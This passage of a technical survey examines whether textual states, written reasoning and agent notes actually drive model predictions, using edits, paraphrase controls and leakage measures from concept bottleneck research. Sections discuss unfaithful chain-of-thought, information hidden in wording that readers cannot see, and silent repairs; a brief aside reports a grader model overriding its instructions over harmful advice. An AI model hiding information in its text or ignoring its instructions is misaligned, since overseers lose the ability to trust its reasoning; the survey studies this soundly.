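5. Let the model continue, and check whether its next paragraph starts with doubt.

Vitenko did this at 200 points where the model had originally continued with an ordinary paragraph and at 200 where it had continued with "Wait".

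| Change to the activation | Doubt follows, at "Wait" points | Doubt follows, at ordinary points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random change of the same size | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

Both edits had the effect their text suggests, and a random change had little effect. The design is better than the caption experiment's because the two edits are expected to have opposite effects and each was tried in both situations. The results also show that an edit's effect depends on the starting point, since the doubt edit could hardly increase doubt where the doubt rate was already 96.5%.

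This probably explains why the doubt edit later failed. Vitenko averaged the differences from 35 points in a single solution and added the average repeatedly while the model worked on other problems. The averaged continue edit shortened the output by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The averaged doubt edit should have produced more doubt, but it did not clearly change the number of doubting paragraphs, about 27 to 29 per solution, at any of three strengths. Subtracting the averaged continue edit nearly doubled that number even at the lowest strength, so it was possible to make the model doubt more.

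All 35 points came just before a paragraph of doubt, so the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add. In the kitchen example, this would be like testing whether a model uses "the fridge is closed" by writing it into states where the fridge is already closed. Opposite texts also did not produce opposite changes. The cosine between the two averaged edits was 0.022, so they were nearly at right angles, whereas opposite directions would give −1.

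The direction produced from an edit also depended noticeably on the edit's phrasing, which a control edit is supposed to rule out. Five paraphrases of the continue edit produced directions with an average cosine of 0.754, where 1 means identical directions. Directions built from different solutions with the same wording had cosines of at least 0.93.

In a textual state, later stages receive the edited words directly. In these experiments, the second model first converts the edited text into activations, and the reasoning model receives only those. On reasoning text, the reconstructed activations captured only about 30% of the variation in the real ones, so an edit may fail because of the conversion rather than because of how the model uses its state. Even when an edit works, the original description may be wrong. One description quoted a sentence that did not appear in the solution, although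 its meaning was close. Vitenko also did not test whether handwritten texts would work equally well without any description of a real activation.

### Altering written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have been altering this text since at least 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. These changes correspond roughly to the deletions, substitutions and control edits described earlier.

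Written reasoning is not strictly mediated, however, because the model still has the question in its prompt when it answers. If someone changes "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 13" and the final answer stays the same, the model may have recalculated the product from the question or corrected the mistake in a later step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with the second possibility by corrupting one step and removing all later steps. The experiments cover syntax, logic and arithmetic, and include only problems the model originally answered correctly.

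The influence of a step seems to depend on where it comes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupted steps stopped affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. The last steps may therefore have little effect, but text written after an answer first appears settled can still correct it. In one of Vitenko's tests, on 387 problems, the model reasoned until it had given the same answer four times in a row when asked. Returning that answer immediately scored 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue as normal. Ending the reasoning there but letting the model write its own final answer scored 3.9 points lower than normal. The two results are compatible because an answer can appear settled long before the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning.

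Tutek and colleagues (2025), whose work *Lie to Me* also describes, instead made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its predictions changed. Unlearning a step could prevent the model from recalculating it when it is missing from the text. But unlearning changes the model's weights, so it may also disturb unrelated knowledge, as other weight edits do.

Arithmetic suits such tests because the expected change is exact. If the next step adds 5, replacing 12 with 13 should change the answer from 17 to 18. The experiment cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* measured how much a corrupted step reduced the model's preference for its original answer. A reduction shows that the step mattered, but a model that switched from 17 to 40 instead of 18 would also count as responsive.

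### Altering an agent's notes

Some agents keep written notes from earlier tasks to help with later ones. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered two kinds of notes in four agent systems. Raw notes are full records of successful attempts, and condensed notes summarize lessons from both successful and failed attempts. The tasks included web browsing, household chores in ALFWorld, mathematics and factual questions.

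Removing the raw notes, or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks, usually reduced the agents' success substantially. Altering the condensed notes usually made little difference, except on some knowledge-based tests, where the two kinds of notes mattered about equally.

Agents that have both condensed notes and fuller records may rely more on the records, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed notes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of web tasks, removing the notes lowered the success rate. But corrupting them, replacing them with unrelated advice, or filling the space with strings of symbols had a negligible effect or slightly improved it. The pattern was similar with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

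If Zhao and colleagues had only removed the notes, they would have concluded that the agents used what the notes said. The substitutions suggest that having some text in that place helped, almost regardless of its content. The agents seem to have used the text without relying much on what a reader would take it to mean, which is a good reason not to rely on deletions alone.

It is weaker evidence about textual world states. The condensed notes contain general advice, and the agent can see the current task for itself, so it can often manage without them. A strictly mediated world model, by contrast, has no source of information about where the milk is other than the textual state. Many of the notes were also too vague to guide any particular action. The experiments mainly measured success, so an agent that followed altered advice but still completed the task would count as unresponsive.

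The same concern applies to *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which rates each of an agent's memories by comparing the agent's task scores with and without it. Memories clearly help in this setting, where an agent with none scored 0.429 and four common memory systems scored between 0.723 and 0.845. But a higher score with a memory does not show that the agent used the memory's meaning. Replacing each memory with unrelated text of the same length would be a useful further check.

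The belief states in Lidayan and colleagues' ABBEL would be better to edit, because the agent chooses its action from the task instructions and the belief alone. In a game of Mastermind, a tester could edit the belief to say that 4518 is the only code left, then repeat the test with 4527. Any reader would expect the agent to guess 4518 after the first edit and 4527 after the second, whatever the secret code was.

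## Why predictions may fail to follow an edit

Suppose a tester moves the milk from the fridge to the table in the textual state and runs "open fridge", but the model still predicts milk inside. The table below lists six possible explanations, each with a check that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | How it could happen in the kitchen | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | The decoder's prompt still contains the history, in which the player saw milk in the fridge | Change the history and keep the state fixed; only a bypass lets the prediction change |
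| Another statement restates the old fact | The state also contains "the fridge holds one item, the milk" | Change every statement about the milk together |
| Prior knowledge overrides the text | Fridges in the training games nearly always held milk | Repeat the edit with an object that has no usual place, such as boots |
| The model corrects an implausible statement | The edit puts the milk on the ceiling, and the model treats this as a mistake | Look for a repair in the updated state |
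| A later stage cannot use the fact | The decoder never learned to predict what a container holds | Score predictions from unedited states, with many different objects in the fridge |
| The reader is mistaken | In this game, a closed fridge refills itself with milk | Start the simulator from the edited position |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If a model is leaky and its state mentions the milk twice, changing both statements may still have no effect, because the prediction can still depend on the unedited history.

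Prior knowledge is easy to confuse with a stage that cannot use the fact, because such a stage falls back on what is usual and the model predicts milk in both cases. An edit that moves the boots out of the fridge can distinguish the two. A model with strong expectations about milk can still follow that edit, but a decoder that cannot use statements about contents will get the boots wrong too.

### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

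A knowledge conflict occurs when a prompt contradicts something a language model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a factual question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London", and cites earlier work in which models often answered from memorised facts instead of the prompt.

Other results point the opposite way. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models received passages with a planted false answer. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted one, 36.2% were otherwise wrong, and 4.3% were correct from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes such disagreements between studies to differences in setup. Some studies show the model a single document, some have it commit to its own answer before it sees the document, and some tell it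 which source to trust. A decoder that receives only a textual state is closest to the single-document case.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied both the instructions and the plausibility of the text. To find which answer a model had learned, they asked it about each candidate answer in several wordings and kept only the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. They then gave it passages that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the learned answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

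In one task, models were told to answer from the passage alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five smaller models.

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

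All five models did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned, but only three did worse with implausible passages than with plausible ones. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched what it had learned.

Another task reversed the instructions, telling the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Plausible false passages therefore led the model to answer wrongly much more often than implausible ones. This suggests that, for a textual state, moving the milk to the table is a fairer test than moving it to the ceiling.

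The figures for the small models are somewhat uncertain. When Sun and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages (57.5% against 44.8% with neutral wording), the reverse of its result in the table. Small models are still relevant because Wang and colleagues built their world model from one with 4 billion parameters. But they trained it to predict from textual states, which may have made it rely more on the text than these general-purpose models do.

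Repeating a false answer from a passage is easier than working out what would follow if that answer were true. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

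In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes/no questions about causes, each with a premise. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

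Some questions may leave it unclear what the model is expected to change, which could explain part of the poor score. In one, the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then decide whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is presumably yes, but a person might reasonably hesitate over what else to change in such a world.

### An edit such as "the ice is hot"

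Some ScienceWorld tasks involve melting, freezing and measuring temperatures. Suppose a tester changes "the ice is cold" to "the ice is hot" in a state, and the action is to put a thermometer in the ice. A reader going by the text expects a high reading, but the model predicts −5 °C.

As in the question about Paris, the model has to set aside one piece of knowledge, that ice is cold, and keep another, that thermometers give high readings in hot things. To find out which it failed to do, the tester can make the same edit to a bowl of soup. Soup can be hot or cold, so the model has nothing to set aside. If the reading rises for the soup but not for the ice, the decoder can use the word "hot", and the failure comes from the conflict with what it knows about ice.

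The tester can also delete the temperature statement to find the model's default prediction. If the reading is −5 °C with "hot", with "cold" and with no statement, the text may have no influence, or too little to change the most likely reply. Repeated sampling could reveal a small influence. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested models on questions about images that defy common sense. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. The paper concludes that the models had perceived the evidence but that prior knowledge suppressed it. Extra attempts also help a model that is guessing, so the gain is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. In the ice example, the tester should compare how often high readings appear with and without the edit.

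The expected change is also less certain than for milk. Some readers would expect hot ice to have melted and might predict that the thermometer is in a cup of water. A language model standing in for the reader may have trouble accepting the premise. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge whether answers matched a reference answer and not to check the facts. It agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.79 and 0.90). In one case, the model under test repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful.

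### Robustness and responsiveness

A designer has good reason to want a model that doesn't follow every statement. Encoders make mistakes, and a model that took "fried(cookbook)" literally would carry the mistake into its predictions. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the small loss of accuracy from their false cost as robustness, though they acknowledge that the experiment does not identify the mechanism. Someone testing transparency, however, wants the forecast to reflect the false cost.

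Research on written reasoning has the same conflict. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and took a changed answer as a sign that the model was probably not ignoring the text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also intervenes in the reasoning, but treats recovery as a success. A model that kept its original answer would therefore do badly in the earlier study and well in the later one.

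One model might compare the false cost with the rest of the state and disregard it as inconsistent. Another might never use statements about costs. Both would forecast the same cash as before the edit and get the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging whether a model should have revised an answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out correct. By that standard, a model deserves credit for rejecting the false cost only if its input contained a reason to. Under strict mediation, if nothing in the state or the actions counts against the cost, a company that really had the cost could have had exactly the same state. Given the same input, the model would disregard a true cost too.

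*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows how much access to evidence can matter. Models had to recover a correct total after being told which component was wrong. When their memory kept the original source, two models returned the true total in 99% and 100% of cases after a true correction, and each did so in all 24 trials after a false one. When the memory was lossy and the source was gone, neither model ever returned the true total, whether the correction was true or false. The later stages of a strictly mediated world model are in a similar position because they cannot go back to the history.

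Training a world model to discount false statements might also make it less responsive to true ones. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports a related pattern in models tested on 800 clinical questions. Models that more readily accepted valid evidence against a wrong answer tended to be less stable when someone pressed them to change a right answer without offering evidence.

### Separating doubt from disuse

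The table compares a model that uses statements but rejects doubtful ones with a model that does not use the edited statement at all.

| Edit | Rejects doubtful statements | Does not use the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: the soup is hot | Prediction follows | No change |
| Implausible: the ice is hot | No change | No change |
| Implausible, but with a reason to accept it | Prediction follows | No change |
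| Corrects an error that caused a wrong prediction | Prediction follows | Not applicable |
| Introduces an error that other statements contradict | No change | No change |

The edits in the second and fifth rows cannot distinguish the two models, so an experiment that used only such edits would not settle the question. The false cost may be one of these edits, depending on what else the states contained.

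For the third row, the tester could add "a spell lets the ice stay solid at any temperature". This removes the physical objection without supplying the answer. As a control, the tester could add the spell but leave the ice cold, which should not raise the reading. Sun and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a plausible contradiction helped four of the five smaller models answer from the passage, and raised Qwen2.5-14B from 70.2% to 85.5%. But repeating the passage could work as well or better, so the tester also needs a version that repeats the edit without a reason.

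The tester has to use different states for corrections and new errors. If the tester corrects a statement and then puts the mistake back, a strictly mediated model receives the same two inputs in reverse order, so the second change adds no information. It is better to correct errors that the encoder made and introduce similar errors into states that were right. The tester often cannot know in advance which errors caused a wrong prediction, but if correcting them improves the predictions, the model uses such statements. If the new errors also do little harm, it is fair to call the model robust, but not if neither kind of edit has an effect.

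The two kinds of edit should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way from 1,000 items. Each item appears in four versions with the same question and possible answers. One version has no added text, one has a hint towards a wrong answer, one has a matched hint towards the right answer, and one has irrelevant text.

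Because the state is text, the tester can also read the updated version to check whether the transition has changed "the ice is hot" back to "the ice is cold", which a prediction alone would not show. Measuring the ice's temperature would not cool it, so this change would be a visible repair. But a transition that regenerates the whole state might write "the ice is cold" by default, whatever the original state said. To distinguish a repair from a default, the tester deletes the temperature statement and runs the transition again. If "the ice is cold" still appears, it was probably a default. If it appears only when the original text was "the ice is hot", the transition responded to the edit by reversing it.

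Anyone with the saved outputs of Wang and colleagues' final model could check whether the transition removed the false cost from the state or left it there while forecasting cash as if the cost did not exist. If the cost is still there, the updated state would still mislead a person reading it, even if the forecast is accurate.

A model may repair an edit without saying so. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recovered from errors in their reasoning more often when the errors were large, when the context made errors more likely, and when the correct value appeared earlier in the context. Conditions that made open recoveries more common made silent ones less common, and vice versa. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of models' own mistakes and found them only where the model had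 probably seen the question in training. The absence of a visible repair is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not notice the edit.

### Information that does not determine the action

A model can also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a nine-by-nine text grid, over 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Its prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so it did not need to remember anything.

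The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from the model's activations. They also estimated from its choices how much it valued each situation. For an action a, the belief-action gap is

gap = max<sub>a′</sub> E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)],

where V(a) is the estimated value of the situation that the action leads to, and E averages over the situations the agent might be in according to the probes. If going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going up has 0.3, an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.5.

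The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model wrote out its reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so the actions became more consistent with the decoded situation. But the situation also became harder to decode. The probe for position identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The size of the fall in the gap is uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, on situations held out from training. With four possible actions, the first figure is not far above chance, so some of the gap may reflect poor estimates of what the agent valued.

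The simplest examples do not depend on those estimates. In three cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall even though the same model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These three cases were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was the correct action. This changed the preferred action in every case where the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. Targeted changes to the activations produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than random changes. The text clearly had a strong influence, but the added sentence was more like an instruction than a statement of fact. Changing a statement such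 as "there is a wall to the right" would be closer to editing a textual world state.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap in games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. The models would have done better in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the information decoded from their activations. Beliefs written into the prompt influenced the models' actions more than the decoded beliefs did, but neither consistently led to better play.

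The agent in the grid had the position of the wall in its input and still chose badly. A strictly mediated world model would fail in the same way if its decoder received "the fridge is locked" and predicted that the door opens. The text is the state, but the decoder uses it poorly. A leaky model has a different problem, because its text is not the state. Its prediction may be right because it comes from the history, not from the text.

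Both models could ignore an edit, but one needs better training for its decoder and the other needs its bypass removed. Their accuracy before the edit can help tell them apart. When locked and unlocked fridges are equally common, a decoder that cannot use statements about locks will often be wrong, whereas a model with a bypass can be right about nearly every fridge.

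## What the test misses when predictions do follow

The text could be a poor guide to a model's predictions even if the model responds to every edit as a reader expects. Suppose the model stops predicting that the milk is in the fridge when the tester moves it to the table, and its predictions stay the same when the tester rewords the sentence. The text may still carry information that no reader would find in it, or leave out something the predictions depend on. The tester may also have missed the edits that fail, or used edits that the model handles differently from states it wrote itself.

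### Information beyond the meaning

An encoder might list facts in the order the player discovered them. Most readers would ignore the order, but a decoder trained on many such lists could learn that the last facts are the most recently discovered. Word choice and formatting can carry information in the same way, by accident or because training rewards it.

The edit test easily misses extra information in the text. If the tester changes where the text says the milk is and the prediction changes to match, the model does use that statement, but the extra information may concern something else, which a reader has no reason to edit. Control edits will catch the extra information if it is in one sentence, but if it is spread over the whole text, rewording one sentence may remove too little of it to change the prediction.

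Researchers have measured this problem in concept bottleneck models. These models convert an input, such as a photograph, into scores for named concepts like "red beak", then predict a label from the scores alone. As in a strictly mediated world model, every prediction must pass through a readable layer. The scores often contain more information than the concept names suggest, which researchers call leakage.

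### Two useless concepts that predict odd and even

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind for handwritten digits. It had two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but the researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. The model then had to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each. Correct answers to the two concepts would not help with this task, so the expected accuracy was 50%, but the model reached 69%.

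It could do so because the scores are probabilities, not yes/no answers. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so the model might give the nine a score of 0.10 and the zero 0.01. A reader would take both to mean "not a four", but the second stage can learn what the difference indicates. A score depends on how far an image is from the model's boundary for fours, so it contains information about the image even when the answer is no. The "is a four" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could be used to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

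*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for leakage. If y is the label, c the yes/no concepts and ĉ the scores, then

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. In the digits experiment, the yes/no answers leave one full bit of uncertainty about odd and even. An accuracy of 69% means that the scores supplied at least 0.11 of it. For a textual state, c would be what a reader understands from the text, and ĉ the exact text.

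Scores can also leak information about other concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes from leakage about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues found this in a second experiment, with three independent concepts and a label that was positive if at least two of them were. They gave the model only the first two concepts. The true values of these two determine the label half the time and otherwise leave it equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best possible AUC is 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.) The model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

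Leaving out a concept made the leakage worse, because the model could predict well only by passing the missing information through the other two. A fixed vocabulary for textual states might encourage similar leakage. For example, Gao and colleagues' updated state has no predicate for whether the fridge was already open, so rewarding a model for correct replies would encourage it to encode this in some other feature of the text. It is unknown whether their model does this.

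### Why separate training is not enough

The obvious remedy is to stop the two stages from learning together. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train them:

- Joint training adjusts both stages at once, so the first has an incentive to add whatever helps the second.
- Sequential training teaches the first stage the concepts alone, then trains the second on its output.
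- Independent training teaches the second stage from the true concept labels.

The 69% came from sequential training, so leakage does not require the two stages to adapt to each other. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding spare, unnamed concepts to absorb the missing information, and removing the correlations between concepts, but neither was enough to prevent leakage. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square do if each value is as common as its negative.

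Independent training on yes/no concepts leaks much less, but Cagliyan and colleagues note that it reduces accuracy considerably. It can also still leak. On the digits, a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the images than Mahinpei and colleagues expected.

Cagliyan and colleagues describe their caption model as leakage-free by construction, because the captioning model is fixed and the classifier never receives the image. This rules out a bypass from the image to the classifier. But it is sequential training, and the classifier can still learn from patterns in the captioning model's word choice. If the captions used "delicate" more often for one species of flower, the classifier could use the word to identify that species, even if its petals were no more delicate than any other's.

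Textual world models such as Gao and colleagues' use joint training, which creates the strongest incentive to leak. Natural language autoencoders are also trained jointly, with one model describing activations in words and a second reconstructing the activations from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by adding a penalty that discourages drift.

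### Rewriting the whole state

The most direct check for hidden information is to have an unrelated model rewrite every statement and shuffle the order, then measure the accuracy of the predictions over many states. If accuracy falls, either the original wording carried extra information or the rewriting lost some of the meaning. The tester can estimate the effect of lost meaning by doing the same with states that a person wrote, which should contain nothing hidden.

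The available results come from other kinds of text, and they are mostly reassuring. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, researchers paraphrased the first part of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and counted how often it still reached its original answer. On most tasks, agreement with the original answer rose smoothly as the paraphrased part grew longer. If the wording had carried a hidden message, paraphrasing would have destroyed it, and keeping more of the paraphrased text would not have helped. On two question sets, AQuA and LogiQA, the rise was flatter at first for reasoning with six steps, but the researchers concluded that any hidden reasoning was not an important source of accuracy.

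Rewording the descriptions from natural language autoencoders reportedly doesn't ruin the reconstructed activations either. But Vitenko's paraphrased edits, described earlier, produced noticeably different directions, so the wording had some effect there. A good result also applies only to the model as tested, since further training could increase its reliance on wording. One possible safeguard is to have several unrelated models rewrite the states during training too, so that the later stages cannot learn to depend on the encoder's wording. The drawback is that the later stages must also handle every mistake in the rewriting.

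A rewrite preserves the encoder's selection of facts, and that selection can itself carry information. Fixed vocabularies also leave little to rewrite except the order and a few equivalent predicates.

### Letting a person write the state, or another model read it

To remove the encoder's choices as well, a person can read the history and write the state from scratch. If predictions from these states are as accurate as predictions from the encoder's states, the later stages can work from ordinary text. The test also detects a private vocabulary, because the person doesn't know it. For example, the model that swaps "open" and "closed" would predict badly from the person's states.

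A person may record more than the encoder does, which could raise accuracy and hide a loss elsewhere. The tester can avoid this by giving the writer a list of topics to cover, taken from the encoder's state. Even if the result is good, the decoder might read human-written states literally but still pick up extra information from cues in the encoder's states, so this test complements the rewrite but can't replace it.

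The tester can also give the encoder's states to a different model and ask it to predict the next observation. If that model does as well as the system's own decoder, the information is available to an outsider. If it does worse, the cause may be that it lacks the rules of the game. Training it on examples would supply the rules, but it could also learn a private vocabulary from them. Training it on states that people wrote and testing it on the encoder's is safer. Even a good result shows only that another model can find the information. A language model might pick up a statistical pattern that a person would miss, so some of the outside readers should be people.

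### Things the text does not mention

The kitchen state doesn't mention a lock, and the model predicts that the fridge will open, presumably because fridges in its training games usually did. Every edit to the existing statements could change the prediction as expected without revealing that it also depends on the assumption that the fridge is unlocked. A reader who makes the same assumption will not notice this until a game includes a locked fridge.

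Strict mediation stops information in the history from bypassing the text, but the model can still draw on the knowledge in its weights and any fixed examples in its prompts. These defaults can be quite specific. For example, Gao and colleagues' strict model predicted a light bulb in a corridor, though nothing in the state supported it. The same sentence appears with a fridge in place of the bulb ("you can even see a fridge") in an example kitchen in one of their prompts for the model without a state, and the surrounding sentences match too. The decoder therefore seems to have reproduced a template and replaced the fridge with a light bulb.

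To find such defaults, the tester can insert statements about matters the state leaves out, ideally two opposite statements in separate runs. If "the fridge is locked" changes the prediction and "the fridge is unlocked" doesn't, the model treated the fridge as unlocked by default. If neither has an effect, the model may not use statements about locks at all. Some formats make this test impossible. Gao and colleagues' vocabulary has predicates for open and closed containers but none for locked ones, and a model trained on it may not use a new predicate correctly.

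Knowing what to insert is harder, because a state omits an unlimited number of things. To find candidates, a program can list every predicted fact that has no counterpart in the state, which would have flagged the light bulb. The tester can also delete everything except the player's location and see what the model still predicts. The first method can miss an assumption, such as one about locks, that never appears in a predicted observation. With the second, the nearly empty state may be so unfamiliar that the model behaves differently.

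The encoder may also omit information it has inferred from the history. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, prompted the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the writing itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when answering from the writing. In a strictly mediated world model, the later stages would receive such information only if the text of the world state happened to convey it.

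More training does not necessarily make a text more complete. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for 500 rounds. Every measure of the descriptions' usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. Two later declined, even though the descriptions kept getting better at reconstructing activations, as they were trained to do. One measured how often the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem, and the other measured how well they revealed a book's period. Training probably replaced some of this information with details that were more useful for reconstruction. A world model rewarded for accurate predictions and short states could similarly drop facts that a human reader would want.

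### Three hundred edits without a failure

Suppose the tester makes n random edits and the model responds correctly to all of them. If the true failure rate is p and the edits are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

With 300 edits the bound is about 1%, and with 30 it is about 10%. The exact figure depends slightly on the method. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a language model that had missed 79 medical hazards by changing some of its internal features. They corrected none, and report an interval that extends to 4.6%. The rule gives 3.8%, which is a little lower because their interval is two-sided.

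Whether the edits are independent matters more. If the 300 edits come from 30 histories, ten from each, and results from the same history are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3), the formula given earlier makes them equivalent to about 81 independent edits, and the bound rises to 3.7%. But a tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same. The clustered bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample also has a failure rate of zero. The cautious choice is to count each history as one observation, which gives a bound of 10%.

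The bound also applies only to the kind of edits the tester sampled. Suppose one statement in 1,000 concerns a gas leak and the model ignores every such statement. A random sample of 300 edits has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The overall failure rate is only 0.1%, well within the bound, but the model fails every time there is a gas leak. To get a 1% bound for gas leaks, the tester would need about 300 edits to statements about them, which would take about 300,000 random edits. Choosing edits by topic would take far fewer, but someone first has to decide which topics matter.

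Editing one statement at a time also misses failures that occur only when edits are combined. Suppose a fridge's electric lock stays shut without power unless the fridge has a battery. The model might respond correctly when the tester cuts the power or adds a battery, but fail when the tester does both. As with joint deletions, there are too many combinations to test them all. The tester can concentrate on statements that a reader thinks are related, but will then miss interactions that no reader expects.

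Results for short forecasts also do not carry over to long ones. If the model fails at 1% of steps and failures are independent, a ten-step forecast has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one failure, and a fifty-step forecast has a 39% chance. Reliability can fall much faster if errors build up. One version of Wang and colleagues' model, which had reinforcement learning but not the initial training on GPT-5.2's examples, scored 92.0 out of 100 for forecasts one week ahead and 29.0 for forecasts ten weeks ahead. A version with only the initial training scored 92.6 and 75.2. These scores measure accuracy, not responses to edits, but a tester who looked only one week ahead would have missed the difference at ten weeks.

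The usual complement to random sampling is a deliberate search for failures, in which people or language models look for edits that the model gets wrong. This is a better way to find rare problems, but an unsuccessful search doesn't put a bound on the failure rate, because the searchers did not choose their edits at random. They may all have overlooked the same kind of statement.

### Edits that look unusual

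An edited state can be unlike anything the encoder would write, and the model may then process it differently. Suppose the decoder normally predicts milk whenever a state contains a kitchen and a fridge, without using the statement that the fridge contains milk. If a tester changes "milk" to "boots" in that statement, the state no longer resembles the training games, and the decoder may use the statement after all. The decoder then passes the test, even though it ignores similar statements in ordinary states.

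A model's response to a statement can also depend on how the statement is presented. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept false facts that carry a tag in the prompt. The models acted on the facts more often when they were written in a narrative style, and it was hard to make them accept the most outrageous ones. An edit written in flowing prose might therefore produce a stronger response than the same statement in a list.

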